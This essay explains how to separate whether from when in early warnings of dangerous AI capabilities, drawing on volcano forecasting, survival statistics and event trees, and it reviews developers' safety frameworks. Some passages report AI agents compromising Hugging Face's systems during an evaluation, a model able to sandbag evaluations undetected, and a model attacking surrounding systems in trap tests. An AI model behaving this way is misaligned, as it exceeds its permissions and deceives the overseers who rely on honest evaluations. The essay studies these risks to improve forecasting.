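# Separating whether from when in early warnings of dangerous AI capabilities

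## Why whether and when are separate questions

An early warning of a dangerous AI capability is a statement, made before serious harm has occurred, that AI models have gained or may soon gain an ability that could cause such harm, such as breaking into protected computer networks. Anyone who issues such a warning must answer two questions. The *whether-question* is how likely the present signs are to end in a harmful event within a stated time limit. The *when-question* is how the time to that event is distributed, if the event occurs. Volcanologists face the same two questions whenever a volcano becomes restless, and they can often give a useful answer to the first but say very little about the second.

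Mount Spurr in Alaska is a recent case. On 12 March 2025, the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Likelihood of Mount Spurr eruption in the next few weeks or months* reported more than 3,400 earthquakes under the volcano since April 2024 and about 6.5 centimetres of ground movement. Sulphur dioxide emissions had risen from less than 50 tonnes a day in December to about 450. The observatory took the gas as confirmation that new magma had entered the crust. It called an eruption "likely, but not certain" within weeks or months, but could not give an exact timeframe. One of the four outcomes it set out was no eruption, because magma had stalled under Spurr in 2004–2006.

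Volcanologists call such a state *unrest*. *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013) defines it as a departure from a volcano's usual behaviour that causes concern because an eruption might follow. Some form of unrest probably precedes every eruption, as Gottsmann and colleagues point out, but plenty of unrest leads to no eruption.

The AI counterpart is a jump in test scores. A *capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. Developers use these tests to check their models against *capability thresholds*, levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which they have said they will add safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs its own evaluations, including simulated company networks for models to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model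 to complete one of these, a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two models had solved the hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders had planted no way in, so the models had to find their own. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the result shows what they can do, but not what a member of the public could get them to do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

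Suppose a warning is about the release of an open-weight model (one that anybody can download, so users can remove its safeguards) that solves Zero Energy. There is a strong case that this will happen, because closed models already have the skill, and AISI has found that two recent open-weight models perform on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. It is much harder to say when. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and nobody knows whether the current one will hold for a test this hard. Estimates of the general pace have also changed. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months. Two further models then substantially beat the faster trend,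 and it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. An actual attack would come later still, because somebody has to want to carry it out, get hold of the model and find a target with weak enough defences.

In both cases, the evidence is better for judging whether than when, for much the same reason. Gas above a volcano is evidence of magma, and a solved test is evidence of a skill, but neither measures how much still stands in the way. In *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn’t*, an account of the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines, Newhall (2021) compares this to knowing that a fuse is lit without knowing its length. Whether magma keeps rising depends on its supply, gas content and viscosity, and on the rock above it. Scientists can observe almost none of this directly, and small changes can decide the outcome. Newhall concludes that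 whether magma erupts at all is partly a matter of chance. The answer to the whether-question is therefore also a probability, though often quite a good one.

### The formula

The two answers combine in one line:

P(event by time t) = p × F(t)

Here p is the probability that the event happens before the outer time limit, and F(t) is the probability that it has happened by time t, given that it happens before the limit. F rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the limit. The formula is the ordinary rule of conditional probability and requires no assumptions about volcanoes or AI. The chance that an event happens early is the chance that it happens, times the chance that it is early if it happens.

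Phillipson and colleagues collected reports of unrest at 228 volcanoes between January 2000 and July 2011. Of the 93 stratovolcanoes (steep cones built up by repeated eruptions) where they knew how long the unrest lasted, almost half erupted, after a median of 35 days of reported unrest. Rounding up gives p = 0.5. Half of these eruptions came within 35 days, so F(35) is also 0.5, and the chance of an eruption within 35 days is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Of a hundred such volcanoes, about 25 would erupt in the first 35 days, another 25 would erupt later, and 50 would not erupt.

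It is easy to get this wrong. The study's abstract has the sentence "50% of stratovolcanoes erupted after about one month of reported unrest", and a hurried reader could take it for a 50% chance of eruption within a month, which is double the right figure. (There is a smaller trap in the data. Phillipson and colleagues counted days with recorded unrest, so where the unrest came and went, the time on the calendar could be longer than 35 days.)

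Because p and F are separate inputs, people can agree on one and differ on the other. Imagine four forecasters looking at the same restless volcano, with an outer time limit of one year:

| Forecaster | p (eruption within the year) | F(35) (by day 35, if it comes) | Chance within 35 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% |
| C | 1.0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% |

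A and B agree on whether the volcano will erupt but differ on when. A mayor who trusts A might move people out this week, whereas one who trusts B has time to repair the evacuation road first. A and D differ on whether it will erupt, though they agree on the timing if it does. A and C disagree on both questions, but a single probability for a single date hides this, because they would give the mayor the same figure for the next 35 days. C is sure that an eruption is coming and expects a long wait, while A thinks there is an even chance that none will come.

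Real volcanoes show similar patterns. In Phillipson and colleagues' data, unrest at large calderas (wide basins left by very large eruptions) also ended in eruption about half the time, but the median run-up was about twice as long as at stratovolcanoes. Only seven of those calderas erupted, and the difference in run-up was not statistically significant, so the comparison is more an illustration than a finding.

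At Spurr, p changed a good deal while part of the answer to when, the expected length of extra warning, stayed about the same. In February 2025 the Alaska Volcano Observatory (2025) called an eruption possible and expected that stronger unrest beforehand might give days to a few weeks of extra warning. In March an eruption became likely. Then earthquakes declined slightly, the ground movement slowed and bad weather stopped the gas flights. The Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Spurr Information Statement April 17, 2025* (2025) lowered the likelihood but still forecast days to weeks of extra warning if an eruption did come. By August the magma had stopped rising, and the Alaska Volcano Observatory (2025) judged the near-term chance of an eruption extremely low and returned the alert level to normal.

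Something closer to the reverse happened at Kīlauea in Hawaii in October 2026. Lava had fountained from its summit 54 times since December 2024, with pauses of two weeks or more. On 10 October the United States Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) reported that the magma chamber was under more pressure than it usually reached before a fountain, but that the ground was deforming too irregularly for scientists to forecast when the next one could come. They were not sure there would be a fountain either, since the magma might move underground or come out elsewhere. The fountain came a week later, and the ground then began to swell steadily again. Big Island Video News' *Another Eruptive Episode At Kīlauea Summit Forecast By Scientists* (2026) reported that by 20 October the observatory was forecasting the next episode between 27 October and 6 November, presuming that the old pattern had returned.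 The evidence about F had changed most.

### Where the formula comes from

Statisticians call p × F(t) the *mixture cure model*. It comes from survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1949 paper by Boag on cancer patients. Boag reasoned that if treatment had permanently cured some patients, the curve of deaths over time would level off below 100%, however long the doctors watched. The model therefore divides patients into those who can still die of the disease, whose survival times F describes, and those who are cured and never will. A restless volcano whose magma stalls corresponds to the cured group, because the eruption never comes. In Boag's data on 121 women with breast cancer, the estimated cured share, based on where the curve levels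 off, is about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 48%.

The medical literature also explains why p is hard to estimate. A patient who died of the disease was not cured. But Amico and Van Keilegom note that when a patient is still alive at the end of the study, the statistician does not know whether that patient was cured. The study therefore has to run at least as long as the longest survival time among patients who are still liable to die, a requirement Maller and colleagues call "sufficient followup." In Boag's data, the curve looks flat after about 90 months, but one more patient died at 120.6 months. A study that stops too early counts slow cases as cures and underestimates p.

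This matters more for AI than for volcanoes. Phillipson and colleagues had eleven years of reports and dozens of eruptions. Powerful AI models have existed for only a few years, so a warning sign that will never lead to harm still looks the same as one that will lead to harm much later. An estimate of p for an AI hazard therefore depends on an assumption about F, which a careful forecaster will state.

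### Forecasts and predictions

Everything so far has concerned *forecasts*, which attach a probability to an event over some period. A *prediction* names a time and a place. People often use the two words interchangeably in the press and in conversation, but a prediction requires much stronger evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Will We Ever Be Able To Forecast Volcanic Eruptions Like Weather?* quotes the geophysicist Jessica Johnson's estimate that only half of the unrest that looks likely to become an eruption does so. That is enough for a forecast but far from enough for a prediction. Scientists can give precise times at a few volcanoes that erupt often, such as Stromboli and Etna in Italy, where they may be able to foresee an outburst some hours ahead. The volcano seismologist Tom Winder told the magazine that such precision is "relatively unusual".

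Forecasters may also hold back because a wrong prediction can do harm. William Chadwick of Oregon State University, who studies Axial Seamount, a volcano on the seafloor off Oregon, told OPB (2024), the state's public broadcaster, that at a really dangerous volcano one would not want to issue predictions one was unsure of, because people might have to evacuate. That is a good reason to withhold a date but a poor reason to withhold a probability, since people near the volcano can do much more if they are told "about even odds this year" than if they are told nothing.

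### The outer time limit

An obvious objection is that forecasters who say whether something will happen but not when seem unable to be proved wrong, because no number of quiet years can disprove "It will happen some day". Rabaul, a volcano in Papua New Guinea, was restless from 1983 to 1985, and the disruption cost more than US$22.2 million at the 1984 exchange rate. Somebody who warned in 1984 of an eruption could have claimed to be right when the volcano erupted ten years later, but that would not have helped the people who had borne the cost of the earlier disruption.

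The objection is correct about warnings with no end date. The remedy is to give every whether-claim an *outer time limit*, a date by which it is judged right or wrong, set so that the claim can fail. This is why the limit is part of the definition of p. Phillipson and colleagues needed a limit to count episodes, so they classed unrest as non-eruptive if no eruption had followed by 31 July 2011. A single calendar date is crude, though, because a volcano that became restless in 2001 had ten years to erupt, while one that became restless in June 2011 had only a few weeks. Counting the limit from the start of each episode would be fairer.

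The limit makes *whether* depend partly on *when*. A short enough limit lowers p only because slow cases no longer have time to finish. But if the limit lies well beyond most plausible run-up times, shifting it by a month hardly changes p, and the two questions are separate enough for the distinction to be useful. For the open-weight model that solves Zero Energy, the end of 2027 would be a reasonable limit. It leaves room for the gap behind closed models to turn out longer than the recent 4 to 7 months, and it is near enough that people will remember to check. The forecaster would state the probability that such a model appears by that date and need not name a month.

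Forecasts for Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano off Oregon, show how hard it is to commit to a latest date for an event. The seafloor sinks when the volcano erupts and swells again as magma returns. Scientists used this pattern to forecast the 2015 eruption seven months ahead, within a one-year window. Chadwick, Nooner and colleagues (2021), in *Axial Seamount*, put the next eruption between 2022 and 2026. In 2024 Chadwick narrowed this, first to 2025 or 2026 and later to the end of 2025. Science News' *An underwater volcano off Oregon didn’t erupt in 2025 after all* reported that the year ended without an eruption. Chadwick (2026) acknowledged on a slide that he was "moving the goal posts again", and the latest date became the end of 2026.

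Few people seem to have concluded that Axial would stay quiet for good. At a public science day in April 2025, Oregon State University researchers invited visitors to guess the date of the next eruption, and the 84 guesses ranged from that same day to late November 2026. The game took for granted that Axial would erupt and was only about when. The missed forecast may well have been wrong only about when, since by January 2021 the seafloor had already regained about 83% of the height it lost in 2015. But a missed limit is also consistent with p having been too high, and a forecaster who extends the limit every December never finds out whether the error was in p or in the timing. The forecast for 2025 therefore has to stay on the record as a false alarm, even if Axial erupts the year after, and the forecast for 2026 counts as a new one.

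## Choosing the event and the signals to watch

Anyone estimating p must first decide what the event is. For a dangerous AI capability, the obvious candidates are a developer training a model that crosses a capability threshold, people who might misuse the capability gaining access to it, and somebody suffering serious harm.

Volcanologists face a similar choice of event, and it can determine whether a warning system looks good or bad. In September 2014, a steam explosion at Mount Ontake in Japan left 63 people dead or missing while the volcano's alert was at its lowest level. No magma reached the surface that day, so the low alert was correct if the event is "magma reaches the surface", but it was a serious miss if the event is "an explosion that can kill hikers at the summit".

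### How the choice changes the answer

Imagine a capability that no model has yet, and a forecaster who sets the outer time limit two years ahead. The forecaster thinks it 90% likely that some model will cross the threshold by then. If one does, there is a 70% chance that attackers get hold of the capability within the two years, and if they get it, a 20% chance that they cause serious harm in the time left. All the figures in this table are invented:

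| Event | Probability within two years | Median wait, if it happens | What should be ready by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses the threshold | 90% | 6 months | Protection of the model against theft |
| Attackers gain access | 63% | 12 months | Safeguards against misuse, repaired software |
| Serious harm | 13% | 18 months | Emergency plans |

The later events are less likely and further off. On the same evidence, a warning that a model will cross the threshold would probably come true, while an unqualified warning of serious harm would be a false alarm about seven times in eight. But the warning of harm would give people three times as much lead time. The choice of event depends on who has to act. A developer's security staff need a warning about the threshold, because a thief can steal a model as soon as it exists. A hospital's IT department mostly needs to know when attackers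 will have the capability.

Access needs a closer definition, because it comes in degrees. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, distinguish how capable a system may become from who may obtain the capability and on what terms. The second matters a great deal for open-weight models. In one experiment they review, researchers undid the safety training of an open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, turn access into a multiplier in a formula for the expected harm from each kind of attack:

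expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

One method is to take the extra harm that AI causes when anyone can use a model through its developer's public interface, and multiply it by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for the public interface, less than 1 if only approved users have access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. The same model can therefore pose very different risks depending on its release, even if its test scores stay the same.

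A model can also cause harm without anyone outside the developer obtaining it. In 2026, AI agents running a cyber evaluation at OpenAI compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 13% in the table doesn't include this route, so it would be somewhat too low for a capability that can cause harm this way.

California and New York laws offer a usable definition of "serious harm". They require developers to address risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. An event defined by a single large incident is easier to judge than one defined by a rise in total losses. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Americans reported losses of only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. AI could add tens of billions of dollars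 to the global total, and nobody would be able to detect the increase in figures this rough.

### Thresholds and margins at three companies

In practice most warnings concern the first event, since the large developers have written thresholds into their safety frameworks. A threshold is of little use if the developer notices it only after crossing it, so a framework also needs a margin between the level that raises the alarm and the level that is dangerous. The margin has to cover the progress models make before the next test and while the developer builds safeguards. If tests come every six months and safeguards take three months to build, that is nine months of progress. If capabilities double every eight months, as AISI estimated for cyber in November 2025, the margin must allow for growth by a factor of 2.2. With AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, the factor rises to 3.8, so a margin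 that was large enough under the earlier estimate may be too small under the later one.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in method. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no numerical margin. It sets four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. One is for models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Another is for models that could stand in for the few specialists able to design new kinds. A third is for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage.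 The fourth is for models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised this fourth threshold in April and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards before release for a model at High, and during development too for one at Critical. For cyber, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Constantin (2026) reported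 in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

Google DeepMind has the most explicit early-warning margin. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has "critical capability levels" for severe harm and, since April, lower "tracked" levels for significant harm. Below each critical level, the company sets an alert threshold, meant to trigger if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. It may also move the threshold after an alert, when it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. That could be a sensible correction of a threshold set too low, but it could also be moving the goal posts, as happened with Axial Seamount. Outsiders could tell which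 only if Google published the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change, but the framework gives no figures for the alert thresholds.

### Whether anyone can measure them

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and a company that adopted all its rivals' best practices would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, and some of the frameworks have changed since. But the criticism of wording still applies to Google's current cyber level, which includes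 the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale".

A benchmark also leaves the event undefined unless it comes with a threshold score. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, found that only xAI had specified the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous capabilities, and that xAI had not decided which scores would trigger a response.

Anterola and colleagues found a deeper mismatch when they compared the companies' cyber thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google's describes how much harm would follow, compared with a world without generative AI. In the terms of the table above, OpenAI defines the first event by itself, while Google includes part of the third event in its definition of the first. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold, and both companies' assessments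 would be correct. A headline that a model has "crossed a cyber threshold" means little unless the reader knows which company's threshold it refers to.

To remedy this, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum. For cyber and biology, they would translate each threshold into expected yearly harm under stated conditions of release. For automated AI research, they would use the observed pace of AI progress. The approach works tolerably for OpenAI's High level and Google's cyber level, which describe roughly the same harm, though their numbers are mostly illustrative guesses. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence in biology too thin to support any figure, which is a problem because biology is where companies first had to act on a threshold they could not measure.

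### "We cannot rule it out"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In one test, it asked volunteers to draw up a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had the model with its safeguards removed. According to the system card, the report Anthropic published with the model, those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who did not. For Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, the ratio was about 1.7. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was over its threshold for helping people with basic training to make such weapons, but it decided it could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to Opus 4 as a precaution and released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary ones.

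The protections included classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges) and tighter security around the model. They were slightly less strict than they would have been a fortnight earlier, because on 14 May Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from many users getting round the safeguards and much less from theft. The protections stayed in place after the provisional label was dropped, and in its 2026 policy Anthropic plans to maintain or improve them.

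OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In June 2025 it had described how it was preparing for models near its High level in biology, which it defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level in biology, but it switched on the safeguards anyway, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests, continuous monitoring, and action against the accounts of people who tried to misuse it.

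Unlike the previous two cases, a cyber case from 2026 shows how such a doubt is resolved. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests on its unreleased model Astra, the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began to monitor all of the model's agentic uses, including those in training and testing, and arranged for government agencies to test it. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. The company released Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on the most advanced cyber functions. Anyone outside the company who waited for the firm finding would have had two days to prepare for the release, compared with 27 for those who acted on the doubt.

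"We cannot rule it out" is an answer to a whether-question, and an incomplete one. It concerns whether the model is already over the threshold. It gives no time for access or harm, and no probability either. A small calculation shows how much this leaves open. Suppose a company starts with a 20% chance that its new model is over the threshold, and uses a test that every such model would pass but that 40% of models below the threshold would pass too. If the model fails, the company can rule the capability out. If it passes, the chance rises to

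0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 38%

If the test were harder, so that only 5% of the models below the threshold would pass, a pass would raise the chance to 83%. The company could truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" in both cases, and also at 3% if it thought that chance too high to ignore.

There is a good case for the phrase, because safeguards can be justified at quite a low probability and a company that waits until it can defend a precise number may wait too long. But giving a rough probability range would not have delayed anything, and other people need one, because a bank deciding whether to bring forward its software repairs has different costs from OpenAI's. The phrase also sets no outer time limit. OpenAI settled the question about Astra, but in August it had not said when it would.

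Google says a model reaches its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. Reaching that level therefore depends on both the model and how much Google knows about it. After better tests, an unchanged model could no longer meet the definition.

### When the signals mislead

Earthquakes and swelling ground may mean that magma is rising, but hot groundwater under pressure can cause both. Volcanologists therefore look for a signal that water alone would not produce. Sulphur dioxide is one of the best, which is why the gas at Spurr was such important evidence. A low reading is only weak reassurance, though, because groundwater can dissolve the gas before it reaches the surface.

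A supposedly decisive signal can also be wrong. When La Soufrière on Guadeloupe began to emit steam and ash in 1976, some scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign that new magma was near the surface. The authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people for months. Other specialists re-examined the glass and found it was not fresh, and no magma erupted.

An AI model may do well on a test because it saw the answers in training, which researchers call contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI did not trust the result. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it cannot have memorised.

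The perfect score had another problem. A test is *saturated* when a model gets everything right, and it can no longer show how far the model's ability exceeds the test or how fast the next model is improving. A saturated test may still be decent evidence of whether a model has a skill, but it is useless for estimating when a later model will reach a higher level. New, harder tests restore the signal but break the series, because their scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

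Other errors make a model look weaker than it is. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time. If attackers do this more thoroughly than the testers did, they will find abilities that the tests missed. Google gives this as a reason for caution in its evaluations, except when the ability is speeding up AI research, because it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself to use its models for that. In the calculation above, suppose that poor elicitation makes a model over the threshold fail the easier test one time in five. After a failed test, the chance that the model is over the threshold is then about 8% instead of zero, so the company can no longer rule the capability out.

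Unlike a volcano, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company pushed the model to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations, which researchers call *sandbagging*, without the monitors catching it. This does not show that Astra sandbags of its own accord, but it weakens any argument that a model cannot do something because it failed a test. In other tests, OpenAI set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of them and Astra in none. Less than a week after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that an absence of failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it alongside signs that the model can recognise a test.

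Finally, a score may be accurate and still be a poor guide to what would happen outside the test. Anterola and colleagues use results from a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps, as their best public measure of cyber ability. They add that these results are not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. The exercise also gives every model the same way in, which a real attacker would have to find. The biological test of Claude Opus 4 was even further from real conditions, since it scored written plans and nobody had to make anything. OpenAI came closer to real conditions with Astra by having experts try the model on real software, where it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. That result is much closer to the wording of the threshold than any benchmark score, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems,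 and OpenAI has not said how many that is.

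## Building an event tree for the whether-question

A high test score is only the first step toward serious harm, and the whether-question covers all the steps. An *event tree* is a diagram that splits an outcome into successive steps and gives each one a probability, assuming the step before it has happened. The method came out of nuclear engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. Five years later, volcanologists were using it at Mount St. Helens.

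### Nine questions about a volcano

Newhall and Hoblitt (2002), in *Constructing event trees for volcanic crises*, set out a general version, and many observatories now use something similar. It has nine questions, from whether the volcano is restless to whether a particular person dies. Multiplying the answers along one branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end:

P(outcome) = P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|2) × … × P(9|8)

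P(3|2) means the probability of step 3 given that step 2 has happened.

Their worked example is an invented volcano, Montaña, which is 3,100 metres high and newly restless. Juan lives in Población, a town 10 kilometres north of the summit, and wants to know how much danger he faces if he stays. The branch below shows one way he could die, in which a moderately large eruption sends a pyroclastic flow (a fast avalanche of hot gas and rock) into the town.

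| Question | Probability | Basis | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the volcano restless? | 1.0 | Observation | 1.0 |
| 2. Is rising magma the cause? | 0.5 | A guess from shallow earthquake swarms | 0.5 |
| 3. Will the magma erupt? | 0.5 | Montaña's history, by Bayes' theorem | 0.25 |
| 4. Will the eruption be moderately large? | 0.15 | Sizes of past eruptions | 0.038 |
| 5. Will it produce a pyroclastic flow? | 0.9 | Nearly all eruptions of this size at Montaña do | 0.034 |
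| 6. Will the flow go north? | 0.3 | The crater rim is 50 metres lower on the west | 0.010 |
| 7. Will it travel 10 kilometres? | 0.2 | A catalogue of 191 flows at real volcanoes | 0.0020 |
| 8. Will Juan be there? | 0.5 | An even chance that a warning reaches him in time | 0.0010 |
| 9. Will it kill him? | 0.95 | People caught in such flows almost never survive | 0.00096 |

Juan's chance of dying this way is about 1 in 1,000, and other branches add to it. Newhall and Hoblitt give the largest eruptions a probability of only 0.05, but flows from these would go north 80 or 90% of the time and reach the town at least 70% of the time. If such eruptions produce flows as often as the moderate ones do, their branch adds about 0.003, three times the risk in the table. This is why the method keeps separate branches for unlikely but very destructive events.

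The third row is the heart of the whether-question. In 400 years of records, Montaña has had 16 episodes of magmatic unrest, and eight of them ended in eruption. Newhall and Hoblitt chose equal numbers as a plausible guess for this type of volcano. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

P(eruption | unrest) = (0.02 × 1) / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 8/392) = 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5

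Here 0.02 is the chance of an eruption in any one year (8 in 400), 1 is the chance that magmatic unrest precedes an eruption, and 8/392 is the chance of such unrest in a year without one. The result, 0.5, matches a simple count, since eight of the 16 episodes of unrest preceded an eruption. Newhall and Hoblitt point out that this is 25 times the prior of 0.02.

That comparison needs care, because 0.02 is a chance per year and 0.5 is a chance per episode. If the same 16 episodes had been spread over 4,000 years, the prior would fall to 0.002, but the chance that the present episode ends in eruption would still be 0.5. The 0.5 therefore doesn't indicate when an eruption would come. To use it as p in the earlier formula, someone has to set an outer time limit and lower the figure to exclude eruptions after that limit. If 80% of Montaña's eruptions came within six months of the first unrest,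 p for a six-month limit would be 0.4, and Juan's risk within that period would be a fifth lower than if p were 0.5.

### Adding a range and a time window

A single number at each node also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Warner Marzocchi and colleagues in Italy addressed both problems with Bayesian event trees, first for Vesuvius in 2004 and then in a general program, BET_EF, in 2008. The user fixes a time window, such as the coming month. The first node gives the chance of unrest in that window, and a later node gives the chance that magma reaches the surface before the window closes. The user reruns the calculation when the window ends or the monitoring data change.

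Each node in BET_EF has a distribution of possible probabilities rather than a single value, and the distribution is wide when the evidence is thin. If a forecaster starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Montaña's eight eruptions in 16 episodes give a distribution centred on 0.5, with 90% of its weight between about 0.3 and 0.7. Eighty eruptions in 160 episodes would give the same centre but narrow the range to about 0.44 to 0.56. The program carries these ranges through when it multiplies the probabilities, so the result also has a range.

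Expert judgement enters all such trees, but in different ways. *Construction of probabilistic event trees for eruption forecasting at Sinabung volcano, Indonesia* (Wright, Pallister and colleagues, 2018) compares three. At Vesuvius, experts decided in advance which monitoring readings would indicate unrest or a likely eruption, and the probabilities follow from the readings. At Soufrière Hills on Montserrat, each expert first answered test questions, and the judgements of those who did well got more weight. The American Volcano Disaster Assistance Program, which helps observatories abroad, has its scientists argue until they agree on a probability. *Using multiple data sets to populate probabilistic volcanic event trees* (Newhall and Pallister, 2014) recommends this last method for crises that leave no time for a more formal procedure.

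### Sinabung, November 2013

Sinabung, in Sumatra, had no eruption on record before 2010. It became active again in 2013, and the American team and its Indonesian partners built six trees between November of that year and October 2014, with windows from two weeks to a year. They used windows of a few weeks for decisions about evacuation. Longer windows are better suited to planning staffing or permanent relocation.

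The team finished the first tree, which covered a two-week window, on 10 November. Small eruptions had become more frequent, and sulphur dioxide emissions had risen from 128 tonnes a day in mid-September to 814 in late October. From this evidence, the scientists estimated a 70% chance that eruptions would continue. They combined several sources to estimate the size of the largest eruption. The volcano's geology alone suggested a 20% chance of a moderately large or larger eruption, 55% for the next size down and 25% for the smallest. Records of more than 1,300 eruptions across Indonesia gave similar shares of 13%, 65% and 22%. Monitoring showed no sign of unusually fast magma ascent, so the scientists saw no reason to expect anything much larger. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.55 gives a probability of about 39% for the most likely branch.

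Eruptions continued, and the largest was the size the team had thought most likely. A new lava dome, which they had given a 10% chance overall, did not appear. But pyroclastic flows travelled up to 3 kilometres, which they had given only a 2% chance. One such surprise can't show that 2% was too low, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

Wright and colleagues think the tree was useful mainly because it emphasized continued eruptions and their likely maximum size. They used whole numbers to avoid false precision, with 95% roughly meaning almost certain, 70% more likely than not, and 50% even odds. *Use of Bayesian event trees in semi-quantitative volcano eruption forecasting* (2015) describes the scientists themselves as the main audience for such trees. Building one makes seismologists and gas chemists say where they disagree, and leaves a record of why they chose each number.

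### A tree for an AI-assisted cyberattack

The same method can start from a jump in test scores. Suppose a new model does far better than its predecessors at breaking into simulated networks. The event is a cyberattack that uses this skill and causes more than a billion dollars of damage, and the outer time limit is six months after the jump. All the numbers in the table are illustrative:

| Step | Probability | Plausible range | Final result over that range |
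|---|---|---|---|
| The measured jump is real | 0.8 | 0.6–0.95 | 1.2%–1.9% |
| The skill reaches people who would misuse it, despite safeguards | 0.5 | 0.2–0.9 | 0.6%–2.9% |
| They attempt a large attack before the limit | 0.4 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.8%–2.8% |
| Severe damage follows before the limit | 0.1 | 0.02–0.3 | 0.3%–4.8% |

The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.016, or 1.6%. The last column shows how the product changes when one step varies across its range and the others are held fixed.

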